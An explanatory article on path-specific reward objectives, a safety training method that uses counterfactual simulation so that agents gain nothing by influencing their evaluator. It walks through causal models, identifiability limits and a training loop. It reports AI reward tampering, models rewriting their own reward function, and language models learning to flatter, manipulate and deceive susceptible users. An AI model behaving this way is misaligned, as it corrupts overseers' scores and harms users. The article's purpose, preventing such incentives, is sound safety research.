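# Training agents on path-specific reward objectives with counterfactual simulation

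## What is a path-specific reward objective?

A path-specific reward objective is a training target that rewards an AI agent for only some effects of its actions. Effects count if they pass through the part of the world the agent is supposed to change, such as a report it writes, but not if they pass through the source of the reward, for example by changing the mood of the person who grades the report. Researchers in AI safety proposed the idea because an agent that learns from rewards may find it easier to influence the grader than to improve the work. The trainer has to estimate the score an uninfluenced grader would have given, because the actual score is usually different. Almost all direct tests so far have been in small simulated environments.

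### Reinforcement learning and the reward process

In reinforcement learning, an agent, which is a program that chooses actions, observes the state of its environment and acts. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called its reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing an action from what it observes, to raise the expected sum of rewards over a run. The standard mathematical model, the Markov decision process, assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Developers also use this procedure to train large language models. The model writes an answer or carries out a task, something scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

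An agent's reward may come from a few lines of code or from a large system of software, sensors and people. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "reward process" for everything that turns what happened into the agent's reward. This includes the reward function, the information that goes into it, and the evaluator, which is any person or program that judges. The paper distinguishes the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designers have in mind, from the observed reward, which is the number the agent actually receives and is trained on.

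An agent tampers with its reward when it influences the reward process so as to break the link between these two quantities. It might alter the reward function, alter the human feedback that shapes it, or corrupt the information the function receives about the world. Reward hacking is a broader term that also covers exploiting a badly written reward function without altering it.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the problem with a grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds. Two floor tiles set the reward for a rock and for a diamond, and stepping on a tile flips its value between −1 and +1. The values are wrong at the start and reward rocks, but visiting the user, who stands on another tile, corrects them. An agent that maximises observed reward sets both values to +1 and collects both rocks and diamonds. This strategy does bring the most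 reward, so the agent's learning is not at fault.

Language models have shown related behaviour. According to the evidence review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), Denison and colleagues trained models in 2024 on a series of environments that were increasingly easy to game, and some of the models then rewrote their own reward function without being trained to. This happened less than one percent of the time and the training sequence was artificial, but further training against such behaviour did not eliminate it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) is closer to the case of a human grader. Language models trained on simulated user approval reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get it. When only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, the models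 learned to identify those users and behaved properly with the rest. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) notes that developers have also reported reward hacking outside such experiments, in their published descriptions of recent leading models.

### An assistant, a report and an evaluator

In an invented example, an assistant takes one of three actions before handing in a report. Under Plain, the default, it writes the report in the ordinary way. Under Research, it puts more work into the content. Under Charm, it leaves the content as it is and tries to influence the evaluator instead, for example with flattery. The score is 10 times the quality of the report, plus 5 if the evaluator is lenient.

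| Action | Quality of the report | Chance that the evaluator is lenient | Expected observed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4.5 |
| Research | 0.7 | 0.1 | 7.5 |
| Charm | 0.4 | 0.9 | 8.5 |

Charm yields 4 points from the report and an expected 4.5 from leniency, for a total of 8.5. Research yields 7 from the report and 0.5 from leniency, for a total of 7.5. Ordinary training therefore leads the assistant to choose Charm, even though its report is exactly as good as the one it would have written by default.

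Preventing the agent from having any effect on the evaluator's state would be convenient, but it is hard to do with human graders. Ward, Everitt and colleagues point out in *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective* that people have to see what the agent did before they can judge it, and what they see may influence them. This can happen even when the agent acts only once.

### Causal models and the incentive to control

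Specifying exactly which effects should count requires a description of what causes what. A structural causal model gives this description with one function per variable, which computes the variable's value from its direct causes and its own random noise. In the example, quality depends only on the action, and the score depends on quality and leniency. Leniency depends on the action and on random noise, which we can represent as the roll of a ten-sided die. The evaluator is lenient after Plain or Research only if the die shows 1, and after Charm if it shows any number from 1 to 9.

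Because the noise is written as a die roll, we can hold the roll fixed and work out what would have happened if the assistant had chosen the other action. The evaluator is lenient on a 1 and strict on a 10, whatever the assistant does. On the other eight rolls, it is lenient if the assistant chooses Charm and strict if it chooses Plain. Leniency adds 5 points, so Charm gains 0.8 × 5 = 4 points on average from making the evaluator lenient, which is its entire advantage over Plain.

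A causal influence diagram represents this structure as a graph. Square nodes stand for the agent's decisions, round ones for chance variables and diamonds for rewards. An arrow into a chance or reward node comes from a direct cause of that node, while an arrow into a decision comes from something the agent knows when it decides. In the example, arrows lead from the action to the score by two routes, one through quality and one through leniency.

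*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses such diagrams to define an instrumental control incentive, which an agent has over a variable when influencing that variable is a way to get more reward. The test is to imagine that the agent could choose its influence on that variable separately from its influence on everything else. *Incentives from a causal perspective* (Everitt, Fox and colleagues) describes this as giving the agent two copies of its decision, one of which affects the world only through that variable. The incentive exists if the choice made with that copy changes the expected reward, however well the agent already plays.

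In the report example, Charm is the best action for observed score, with an expected score of 8.5. If the assistant chose Charm but the evaluator had the leniency that would have followed Plain, the expected score would drop to 4.5. By this test, the assistant has an instrumental control incentive over leniency. If the evaluator instead had the leniency that follows Charm but received the report that Research would have produced, the expected score would rise to 7 + 4.5 = 11.5. The assistant therefore also has an instrumental control incentive over quality, which is the one its designers want it to have.

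The diagram alone is often enough to identify an agent's incentives, without any numbers. Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive over a variable if and only if a directed path (a chain of arrows all followed forwards) runs from the decision through the variable to a reward. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gave an earlier version of this criterion, using the example of a lecturer who cares about test results and must decide whether to put a lecture online. Attendance lies on a path from the decision to the results, so the lecturer may have a reason to control it. Student illness affects attendance, but no arrow leads from the decision to illness, so the lecturer has no incentive to control illness. *MONA* (2025) uses the criterion to distinguish an ordinary reinforcement learning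 agent, whose control incentives cover every later state and reward of a task, from an agent whose training rewards each step separately, and whose incentives stop at the current step.

A diagram admits an incentive if some set of functions that fits the diagram would produce it, even if the real functions do not. For example, an arrow from the action to leniency is compatible with an evaluator who is unmoved by flattery. So a path shows only that the incentive is possible, whereas the absence of a path rules it out however capable the agent becomes, provided the diagram is accurate. Anyone who wants to remove an incentive without guessing how strong it is will therefore try to remove the path.

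### Delicate and robust state

If every path from action to reward were cut, the agent would have nothing to learn from, so the designer has to choose which paths to cut. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, do this by dividing the state of the world into two parts. The agent may change the robust state, S, to earn reward, but it should not use the delicate state, Z, as a means to reward. In the example, S is the report and Z is the evaluator's leniency.

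Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world delicate when it is both subtle and manipulable. A state is subtle when it is hard to specify a reward for it. There may be no defensible ranking of its values. For example, it is not obvious which political opinions a news recommender should give its readers, and many people would say it shouldn't aim for any. Or a ranking may exist, but nobody trusts the designers to write it down. The law may forbid the reward, as it might for an agent that trades an asset and could manipulate its price. Designers may also leave a variable out of the reward on purpose because it has another use, such as a performance measure that a second agent relies on.

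The remaining difficulty, which matters most for reward processes, is that even a clear rule can be unenforceable. If Z is the mechanism that issues rewards, a modified Z may no longer penalize the agent for modifying it. For example, a penalty for flattering an evaluator does little good if that evaluator decides whether to impose it.

A manipulable state is one where deliberate action can easily cause harm. Many things withstand accidents but not deliberate effort, which Farquhar and colleagues illustrate with the distinction between safety and security in computing. For example, a program that makes users type a confirmation before deleting their files protects against accidental deletion, but doesn't stop someone who intends to delete them.

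Farquhar and colleagues warn that dropping Z from the reward formula fails to deal with it whenever Z and S interact. Suppose that a lenient evaluator also gives the assistant more time and better tools for its next report. Even if the formula rewarded only quality, Charm would still be rewarded one report later, because it makes the evaluator more lenient, which improves the quality of the next report. Changes in the robust state can also affect the evaluator. Any scheme for cutting the agent's paths through Z has to block these indirect paths as well as the direct arrow.

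The third property, stability, is not part of the definition of delicate state, but removing an agent's incentive to influence a state improves safety only if the state is stable. A state is stable if it withstands unmotivated action, meaning that the side effects of an agent's other activities are unlikely to be bad. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to a puzzle box, which opens easily for someone who knows where to press but stays shut when used as a hammer. In the report example, leniency is stable by construction because Research leaves its probability at 0.1. Whether a real evaluator's leniency is stable is an empirical question. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the implementation of a reward function might be stable because engineers can isolate it, and that political preferences might be stable because they already withstand pressure from many sides. They also concede that proving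 a state stable seems hard, although one bad example is enough to prove it unstable.

### What the objective rewards

The idea goes back to Taylor's 2016 *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, and Taylor credits Chris Olah with it. Taylor's example is an agent that maximises its reward signal while ignoring its own effect on the program that computes the signal. In 2022, Farquhar and colleagues extended the idea to many time steps and to worlds with both delicate and robust parts, and called it path-specific objectives.

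*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013), which first appeared in 2001, had already defined the causal tool these objectives use: effects that travel along some routes and not others. In one of Pearl's examples, a drug gives patients headaches, so they tend to take aspirin, which may itself affect the disease. The drug's effect apart from the extra aspirin is the difference between a patient's outcome with no treatment and their outcome if they took the drug but only as much aspirin as they would have taken without it. That amount varies between patients and need not be zero, since some people take aspirin anyway. Pearl distinguishes this natural effect from the effect found by prescribing everyone the same dose of aspirin.

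A path-specific effect generalises the aspirin case. We choose a reference action and the arrows of the graph along which a change may travel. We then compute the outcome of the new action, giving each function new values along the chosen arrows and reference values along all the others. The path-specific effect is this outcome minus the outcome of the reference action.

An agent with a path-specific objective learns to maximise a path-specific effect. The effect is measured relative to a default action, or a default policy over a longer run, and the permitted arrows exclude every route into the delicate state. In practice, the trainer computes the reward using the value Z would have had in the default case instead of its real value. Statisticians call this substitution imputing.

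With Plain as the default action, the calculation treats the evaluator as lenient only when the die shows 1, whichever action the assistant takes. Plain still scores 4 + 0.5 = 4.5 and Research still scores 7 + 0.5 = 7.5, but Charm scores 4 + 0.5 = 4.5 instead of the observed 8.5, so the agent picks Research. Relative to Plain, Research adds 3 points along the permitted path and Charm adds none. Measuring effects this way subtracts Plain's 4.5 points from every score, which doesn't change which action scores highest.

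The agent's action still affects the real evaluator's leniency, so a charmed evaluator would still write down a generous score. But training does not use that score, so the agent gains nothing by charming the evaluator.

The objective removes a reason to influence the evaluator but does not forbid influence. If Research were unavailable, the assistant's two remaining actions would both score 4.5. The objective does not break this tie, so an agent that chose at random would charm its evaluator half the time. If Charm produced a better report than Research, the agent would choose Charm for the sake of the report, and the evaluator would become lenient as a side effect. This is why stability is also needed.

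Ward and colleagues contrast path-specific objectives with impact measures, which penalise an agent for changing something relative to a baseline. Such a penalty would discourage Charm even in a tie. It would also give the agent a reason to prevent changes in the evaluator's state that would have happened anyway. For example, a recommender penalised for every departure from the baseline would have a reason to stop a reader's interests from broadening naturally. Under a path-specific objective, the recommender gains nothing by either preserving or shifting the reader's interests.

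Imputing removes welcome influence along with the unwelcome kind. Suppose the assistant honestly explains a difficult point, and the evaluator understands the report better and so scores it higher. The evaluator would not have had this improved understanding under Plain. If it belongs to Z, the explanation earns nothing beyond what it adds to the report's quality. Farquhar and colleagues describe choosing what to treat as delicate as a complicated ethical decision. Here the designer must draw quite fine distinctions, putting the evaluator's susceptibility to flattery into Z while perhaps leaving out the evaluator's knowledge of the subject.

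## Why are observed rewards not enough to train on?

A path-specific objective needs the score that the agent's real report would get if the evaluator were in the state the default action would have produced. A single run may not include that combination of report and evaluator state. In the running example, the Charm report gets 4 points from a strict evaluator and 9 from a lenient one.

The trainer cannot tell from the log alone which Charm scores to correct. Nine in ten Charm runs end with a lenient evaluator and a score of 9. In one of those nine, the evaluator would also have been lenient after Plain, so the 9 is right. In the other eight, the score should be 4. The log does not record the die roll, so all nine runs look the same.

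When the agent takes action a, ordinary training observes the reward R(S(a), Z(a)), where S(a) and Z(a) are the robust and delicate states that follow. Running the default action ā as well gives R(S(ā), Z(ā)). The path-specific objective needs R(S(a), Z(ā)), which neither run gives.

Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, follow Pearl in sorting causal questions into three layers, called seeing, doing and imagining. Whether braking hard will prevent an accident is a question about doing, while whether it did prevent one is a question about imagining. Reinforcement learning normally deals with doing, since the agent tries an action and sees what follows. R(S(a), Z(ā)) belongs to imagining, because it depends on what two different actions would have led to in the same situation. Data from trying actions can answer some questions of this kind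 but not others.

### Reweighting the log of a single decision

The trainer can sometimes recover the average of R(S(a), Z(ā)) even though its value in each run is out of reach. The average is enough, because training maximises expected reward. Take a task with one decision, a log that shows the evaluator's state, and no hidden variable that influences both that state and the score. The expected path-specific reward of action a is then

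sum over z of E[R | a, z] × P(z | ā)

where E[R | a, z] is the average reward in runs where the agent chose a and the evaluator ended up in state z, and P(z | ā) is how often that state follows the default action. For Charm this gives 4 × 0.9 + 9 × 0.1 = 4.5. The scores come from Charm runs and the frequencies come from Plain runs, so no run has to contain the pairing.

Reinforcement learning usually uses a reward for each run, so it is easier to apply the same calculation as weights on those rewards. The trainer multiplies each run's reward by P(z | ā) / P(z | a), the probability of the run's evaluator state after the default action divided by its probability after the action taken. A Charm run gets weight 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 if the evaluator stayed strict and 0.1 / 0.9 = 1/9 if it turned lenient. The average is 0.1 × 9 × 4 + 0.9 × 1/9 × 9 = 4.5, as before. The evaluator is as likely to be lenient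 after Research as after Plain, so Research runs get weight 1 and keep their average of 7.5, and the agent learns to choose Research.

The weights make the estimate noisy. A weighted Charm score is 36 one time in ten and 1 the rest of the time, which has a standard deviation of 10.5. If the trainer could observe R(S(a), Z(ā)) directly, the score would be 4 nine times in ten and 9 otherwise, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Reweighting therefore needs 49 times as many runs for the same precision. The noise grows as the agent gets better at charming. If Charm made the evaluator lenient 99% of the time, the rare strict run would have a weight of 90 and the standard deviation would rise to about 36.

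Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, run into the same computational limit while training language agents that answer questions by searching and reading. To measure a decision's value, they return to a saved state, try an alternative, and compare the final scores. Replaying every decision would take too much compute, so they predict each decision's value, replay a random subset, and divide the observed prediction error by the probability q of having picked that decision. They prove that the variance of the resulting estimate is σ²/q + (1/q − 1)(d − Δ)², where σ² is the noise in one replay, d is the predicted value and Δ is the true value. When q is 1/20, the noise term is 20σ², and a better predictor does not reduce it.

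Meng and colleagues choose q and keep it above a minimum. In the report example, the corresponding probability is the chance that the evaluator stays strict after Charm. Nothing keeps this probability above a minimum, and any training that makes the agent more charming lowers it.

The method breaks down when the probability of a strict evaluator reaches zero. If Charm always works, the weight for a strict evaluator is 0.9 divided by 0, and there is no run to apply it to. The lenient runs get weight 0.1, so the estimate is 0.9, far below the true 4.5. That error counts against Charm, but people often divide by the total weight to steady the estimate, which here gives 9 and makes Charm look better than Research. The agent would then learn to charm its evaluator so reliably that the log has no strict-evaluator runs to correct the estimate. Even when Charm works only 99% of the time, a batch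 of 100 Charm runs has no strict evaluator in it more than a third of the time.

A hidden common cause creates a different problem. Suppose the one evaluator in ten who resists charm, the one with a roll of 10, is also an enthusiast for the subject who gives every report 4 extra points, and the log doesn't record this. Plain, Research and Charm are now truly worth 4.9, 7.9 and 4.9. But every evaluator who stays strict after Charm is an enthusiast, so strict Charm runs score 8, and the reweighted average for Charm is 0.1 × 9 × 8 + 0.9 × 1/9 × 9 = 8.1. The agent therefore learns Charm. The estimate is too high because the weights treat these enthusiasts as representative of all the evaluators who are strict after Plain, when only one in nine of those is an enthusiast.

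### An assumption that experiments cannot check

Even for a single decision, the formula requires a stronger assumption than the absence of an obvious hidden cause. As Robins and Richardson (2010) explain in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, the score that the agent's report would get from an evaluator in any given state must be independent of the state the evaluator would have been in after the default action. Statisticians call this a cross-world independence because it links what would happen under one action to what would happen under another.

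Pearl's structural causal models include the assumption because they give each variable its own independent noise. Robins and Richardson also study weaker causal models that omit the assumption but make the same predictions for every experiment on the variables in the graph. They construct a case in which all the experimental predictions are correct but the formula gives the wrong answer, and no experiment on those variables could reveal the error.

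To check this by experiment, a researcher would have to apply the default action, record the evaluator's state, and return the evaluator to exactly its earlier condition. The researcher would then apply the other action, put the evaluator into the recorded state, and read off the score. Robins and Richardson point out that this kind of reset is usually impossible in the real world, for example when the outcome is death. It is possible for software that can be saved and restored, as Meng and colleagues do with the state of their agents' search tools, but a person cannot be returned to the moment before reading a flattering note.

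Sometimes a different experiment answers the question. Robins and Richardson discuss an example of Pearl's in which smoking affects heart attacks partly by raising blood pressure, and the question is how many heart attacks smokers would have if their blood pressure were what it would be without smoking. If nicotine affects heart attacks only through blood pressure, and nothing else in the smoke affects blood pressure, then a trial of nicotine-free cigarettes gives the answer, because they remove the effect through blood pressure and keep the rest. Similarly, a trainer who can deliver the report to the evaluator without the charm can collect uninfluenced scores. Without such a separation, the trainer has to take the assumption on trust.

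### Several steps and the recanting witness

The problem is worse when the agent acts more than once, as agents usually do. Suppose the assistant writes two reports, and the quality of the first affects how leniently the evaluator judges the second. The first report earns reward directly, which the objective permits, and also by changing the evaluator, which the objective excludes. To compute the path-specific reward, the trainer needs two versions of the first report: for the permitted path, the actual report, and for the excluded path, the report that the default action would have produced.

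Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, proved that this double use is exactly what makes the effect impossible to compute from experiments. The effect of X on Y is out of reach if and only if there is some variable W, other than X itself, with a permitted path from X to W, a permitted path from W to Y, and a blocked path from W to Y. The "if" part always holds. The "only if" part requires that no hidden variable influences two variables in the graph. They call W a recanting witness because it "tries to have it both ways": along one route it behaves as if X had one value, and along the other as if X had a different one. (Farquhar and colleagues restate the criterion with an extra "no" that reverses it, but they apply it correctly.)

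Their medical example shows that the causal graph decides whether experiments can determine a path-specific effect. The AIDS drug AZT can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and headaches, which patients treat with painkillers. Everything except the headaches affects survival directly. No set of experiments on these variables can determine how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without it, because pneumonia affects survival both directly and through the antibiotics. Experiments can answer the same question about painkillers, because headaches affect survival only through the painkillers. In the delicate-state problem, Farquhar and colleagues identify the robust state after the first action as a recanting witness, the role pneumonia plays here, so experiments can't determine the path-specific effect in any task longer than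 one step.

In the smallest example, a fair coin U determines a finding S, which is either 0 or 1. An assistant sends its evaluator a draft and then a final report, both containing S. The evaluator remembers the finding from the draft, so its memory Z copies S. The reward is 1 if the finding in the final report differs from Z, and 0 otherwise. Under the candidate action, S = U. Under the default action, S = U in model 1 and S = 1 − U in model 2.

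| Coin U | S under the candidate | S under the default, model 1 | S under the default, model 2 | Path-specific reward, model 1 | Path-specific reward, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The path-specific reward compares the candidate's finding with the memory that the default draft would have left. The two always agree in model 1, so the reward is 0, and always differ in model 2, so the reward is 1.

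No experiment can distinguish the models. Whichever action the assistant takes, each finding occurs half the time and the observed reward is always 0. If an experimenter fixes the finding, the evaluator remembers it and the reward is still 0. If the experimenter fixes the evaluator's memory instead, the reward is 1 half the time, under either action and in either model. If the experimenter fixes both, the reward depends only on whether they match. More data would not help, because these frequencies are already exact.

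This difference can change which action the agent should learn to choose. If a third action had a path-specific reward of 0.6 in both models, the agent should prefer it to the candidate in model 1 but prefer the candidate in model 2. Avin and colleagues prove their theorem with a less extreme pair of models, in which a noise variable takes three equally likely values. Every experiment also has the same results in both of these models, but the probability of the outcome along the permitted paths is 1 in one model and 5/6 in the other.

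### Why a drug study escapes the problem

In *Estimation of Personalized Effects Associated With Causal Pathways*, Nabi, Kanki and Shpitser (2018) optimise a path-specific effect to find treatment rules for HIV patients that make the most of a drug's chemical effect. Observed outcomes also depend on adherence, because toxic drugs work less well when patients stop taking them. They therefore optimise the outcome a patient would have if adherence were what it would have been under a reference treatment that is easy to take. They illustrate the method on data from a Nigerian treatment programme.

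The causal model in this work covers any number of stages, and Nabi and colleagues prove that the target is computable from the observed data in all of them. Farquhar and colleagues describe the work as limited to a single time step, which would explain why it works, but that limit applies only to some of the estimation methods. A patient's intermediate outcome, such as an immune cell count after the first treatment, affects later health both directly and through later adherence, so it could be a recanting witness.

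Nabi and colleagues reset only the arrows from the treatments to adherence, so later adherence still responds to the patient's intermediate outcome in the ordinary way. That outcome therefore has one value throughout the calculation, the value it would take under the chosen treatment and reference adherence. This agrees with a general result of Avin and colleagues that every path-specific effect experiments can determine is equivalent to one that blocks only arrows leaving the action.

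A trainer could make the same choice for the assistant by removing the direct effect of each action on the evaluator's leniency while letting leniency respond to the quality of earlier reports. The trainer could then compute the value from logs, provided that the logs contain the relevant states, each combination occurs often enough, and no hidden variable affects both leniency and the score. However, the path from action to report to leniency to later score stays open, so the agent has an incentive to write reports for their effect on the evaluator. That may be acceptable if good work should earn goodwill, but it is a bad choice if the report itself can manipulate the evaluator.

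### Assumptions that settle the answer

Farquhar and colleagues also cut the path through the report, so they need another source of information about which world the agent is in. Robins and Richardson examine two assumptions that would provide this information.

One possible assumption is that the witness under the candidate action is independent of the witness under the default. In the coin example, the default draft would then contain either finding with equal probability, whatever the candidate's draft contained, and the path-specific reward would be 1/2. A trainer gets the same value by running the default action separately and pairing its evaluator with the candidate's report at random. Independence fails when anything influences the witness under both actions. It is implausible here because two drafts by the same assistant from the same sources have a lot in common.

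The other is that the witness under one action is a fixed function of the witness under the other action. For a continuous quantity, it is enough that the ranking stays the same, so a report that is better than another under the default is also better under the candidate. In the coin example, keeping the order means S = U under both actions, which is model 1, and the reward is 0. But flipping every finding is also a fixed function, and that is model 2.

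So the same data give 0, 1/2 or 1, depending on the assumption. Robins and Richardson stress that neither assumption restricts what anyone could observe, so no data could be used to choose between them. They "do not advocate blithely adopting such assumptions" just to get a number.

In some cases the joint behaviour of the two drafts does not affect the expected reward. Avin and colleagues mention linear models as an exception to their criterion. If the reward is a sum of one term for the report and one for the evaluator's state, its expected value depends only on the average of each term, and separate runs supply both averages. The score in the running example, 10 times quality plus 5 for leniency, has this form. Real grades are probably not additive. A lenient evaluator may raise the score of a bad report a great deal and that of a good one hardly at all, and then the expected reward depends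 on which reports are paired with which evaluators.

A simulator also removes the ambiguity, because the programmer knows the functions and can replay the same random numbers under both actions. If the code sets S = 1 − U under the default, the path-specific reward is 1, with no further assumption. This is why Farquhar and colleagues propose computing the objective in simulation. The result is exact only for the simulated world. Two programs can produce the same outcomes with the same frequencies and still use their random numbers differently, as models 1 and 2 do, and no real-world experiment can establish which program is correct.

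A wrong choice here mostly reduces accuracy. Farquhar and colleagues note that their approximations remove the incentive to control the delicate state even when they misjudge the size of the effect, as long as the imputed state does not depend on the action. In the coin example, a trainer who assumed independence would be off by 1/2 in either model, but the agent would still gain nothing by altering the evaluator's real memory. Reweighting is riskier because it starts from scores given by an evaluator the agent has already influenced, and a mistake in the weights can let that influence back into the reward.

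### Bounds instead of a single number

Instead of assuming an answer, one can compute the range of answers that the data allow. For a single decision, Robins and Richardson derive the tightest possible bounds without cross-world independence and find that these may be quite informative. *Partial Counterfactual Identification from Observational and Experimental Data* (2021) gives a general method for variables with finitely many values. It shows that hidden noise, however complicated, can be replaced by a noise variable with finitely many values without changing any counterfactual probability. The range can then be found by solving an optimisation problem, and the solution is provably the tightest range.

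In the coin example, each value of the noise is one of four tables that list the finding under the candidate and the finding under the default. The unknowns are the tables' probabilities, which must make each finding come up half the time under each action. One solution puts all the probability on the two tables where the findings agree, and another puts it all on the two where they differ. The path-specific reward can therefore be anything from 0 to 1, and the data don't narrow this range. If instead the candidate led to finding 1 with probability 0.9 and the default did so with probability 0.1, the findings would have to differ at least 80% of the time, and the range would narrow to between 0.8 and 1. Bounds are most useful when the actions have fairly predictable results.

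To train on a path-specific objective, the trainer has to work out what the default action would have led to, but can observe only what the agent's real action led to. In *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025) prove exact formulas for the smallest and largest probability that each next state would have had under another action, given the transition that actually occurred. The formulas avoid the need to go through every table that gives a next state for each combination of state and action. There are 729 such tables with 3 states and 2 actions, and 10^40 with 10 states and 4 actions.

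Without further assumptions, many of these ranges run from 0 to 1, and the looseness compounds over several steps. Lally and colleagues add two conditions. Counterfactual stability requires that the outcome switch only if the change of action raised the new outcome's probability by a larger factor than the observed outcome's. Counterfactual monotonicity requires that observing an outcome never lower its probability in the imagined case, and never raise the probability of an outcome that was possible but didn't happen. In one of their small examples, the range for a transition with an ordinary probability of 0.6 shrinks from the whole interval between 0 and 1 to exactly 0.6.

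The usual alternative is to pick one causal model, most often the Gumbel-max model, which adds random noise to the log-probability of each possible next state and selects the state with the highest total. It satisfies stability and gives the same transition a probability of 0.65. Lally and colleagues object that the destination was possible in the real run but did not occur, so it should not become more likely in the counterfactual run. Their formulas also run 4 to 251 times faster than the Gumbel-max calculation.

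These conditions are still assumptions about things nobody can observe. In the coin example, the two findings are equally likely under both actions, so stability does not allow the finding to change, and the method would choose model 1 and give a reward of 0. That is sensible if the candidate and the default are similar ways of writing a draft. But if the candidate action is to present whichever finding the assistant would otherwise have left out, model 2 is the true one, and the stability condition rules it out.

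All of this assumes that the transition probabilities are known, but in practice we only have estimates from a limited number of runs. In *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) replace each probability with an interval that the data support. They derive bounds that hold for every process within the intervals and every causal model that fits it and meets the two conditions. The bounds are exact in all but one case, where they are wider than necessary but still valid. In an example from the paper, the best estimate of the probabilities implies that a different dose would have prevented a sepsis patient's bad outcome, but other estimates that fit the data equally well imply that the patient would have deteriorated on either dose.

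Both papers use their bounds to look for actions that would have led to better results even in the worst case. A trainer could do the same with a path-specific objective by rewarding each action with the lowest value consistent with the data. For the coin, with no added conditions, that value is 0, so the agent would choose the action with the certain reward of 0.6. That action is the best choice in model 1 but earns 0.4 less than the best choice in model 2.

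## How is the counterfactual reward computed during training?

A simulator can present the agent's report to an uninfluenced evaluator, a combination that no real run contains. The trainer can save the simulator's state, run it forward under one action, then restore the saved state and run it forward under another, overwriting any variable along the way. We assume for now that the simulator is accurate. The trainer needs access to the evaluator's state, but the agent does not. Farquhar and colleagues note that the designer can compute the objective even when the agent cannot observe all of Z.

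### The objective as a formula

Farquhar and colleagues define the path-specific objective for one decision at a time. In slightly simplified notation, the objective for a candidate action a is

PSO(a) = SE_G′(a, ā; U, ε)

The symbols have these meanings:

- ā is the default action.
- U is the return, the sum of rewards from this decision to the end of the run.
- ε is all the random noise in the model. Once ε is fixed, each action has exactly one outcome.
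- G′ is the causal graph with some arrows removed. The arrows that remain are the ones along which the action's effect counts.
- SE is the path-specific effect of a on U, relative to ā.

The definition also needs a policy π for later decisions. The trainer uses the policy that the agent currently expects to follow, so only a remains to be chosen.

From the current decision onwards, G′ omits every arrow from an action or the robust state S to the next value of the delicate state Z. It keeps the arrows out of Z. Z can still change over time and affect everything it affected before, but the agent's actions can no longer affect Z.

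Proposition 1 of the paper turns this definition into something a program can calculate:

PSO(a) = U(a, π, Z(ā)) − U(ā, π)

The first term is the return from taking a and then following π while Z takes the values it would have had after ā. The second term is the ordinary return after the default action. Farquhar and colleagues treat it as a constant because it is the same for every a. In the report example, it is Plain's 4.5 points.

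Z(ā) replaces the real Z wherever Z acts as a cause, including in the reward, the function that produces the next robust state, and the observations the policy uses for later decisions. For example, if a lenient evaluator gives the assistant more time for its next report, the calculation must exclude both the extra time and the extra points.

### The training loop

The formula translates into the following steps for each decision.

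1. Save the complete state of the simulator, including its random-number generators.
2. Run the default from the saved state to the end of the task and record the value of Z at every step.
3. Return to the saved state, take the candidate action, and follow the current policy from there. At every step, overwrite Z with the recorded value before the simulator computes the reward, the next robust state and the agent's next observation.
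4. Add up the rewards from this second run.
5. Update the policy on that sum and ignore the observed score.
6. Return to the saved state once more, take the action without overwriting anything, and begin again at the next decision.

The run in step 3 is a counterfactual rollout, a simulated run in which some variables keep the values they would have had under other behaviour. When Charm makes an evaluator lenient who was strict in the default run, the program sets the evaluator back to strict and computes a score of 4 instead of 9.

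Step 6 matters because the agent will meet real evaluators in many different states. Training from states that actually arise lets it learn to respond to an evaluator who has become lenient for some outside reason, without rewarding it for causing the leniency.

Running the full loop on a task with 20 decisions takes 420 simulated steps, compared with 20 in ordinary training, because the first decision needs two runs of 20 steps, the second two runs of 19, and so on. Scoring only a random subset of decisions reduces this. The added computation also depends on where the substitution has to be made. In a small simulation of news recommendation, Farquhar and colleagues needed it only in the score used to decide which recommenders to copy, and it added less than 15% to the training time.

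Everitt and colleagues give pseudo-code for a similar calculation in their work on reward tampering, where Z is the reward function. Their program samples the states that a candidate policy would lead to, separately samples the reward functions that a fixed safe policy would have led to, and scores the states with those functions. It uses the sampled reward functions only to compute the rewards. This is enough because they assume that the reward function is private, meaning that it has no direct effect on the rest of the world. That assumption fails when, for example, an evaluator hands out extra time.

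For a task with a single decision, the trainer can alter the simulator once and then train as usual. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund do this for two small signalling games (*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, 2023). They remove the causal link from the agent's signal to the other player's choice, give that choice the distribution it would naturally have, and train the agent in the altered game.

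### Four ways to fill in the evaluator's state

The recorded values in step 2 don't have to come from a full simulation of the default. Farquhar and colleagues compare four rules for setting these values. In the rules, s and z are the robust and delicate states at the moment of the save.

| Rule | Value used for Z at a later step | What the trainer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | A draw from the states that a fixed default policy would lead to, starting from s and z | A simulator of the whole system, including how Z responds to the default policy |
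| State baseline | A draw from a hand-written or estimated rule for how Z changes, starting from s and z | Knowledge of how Z tends to change |
| Fixed state | z itself | A record of z, and reason to expect little change |
| Ordinary dynamics | Whatever value Z takes under the agent's own behaviour | Nothing extra, but the incentive to control Z remains |

Farquhar and colleagues regard the policy baseline as the most principled rule and the state baseline and fixed state as heuristics. The last row is standard reinforcement learning, which is useful for checking the code because the loop should return the same scores as ordinary training under this rule.

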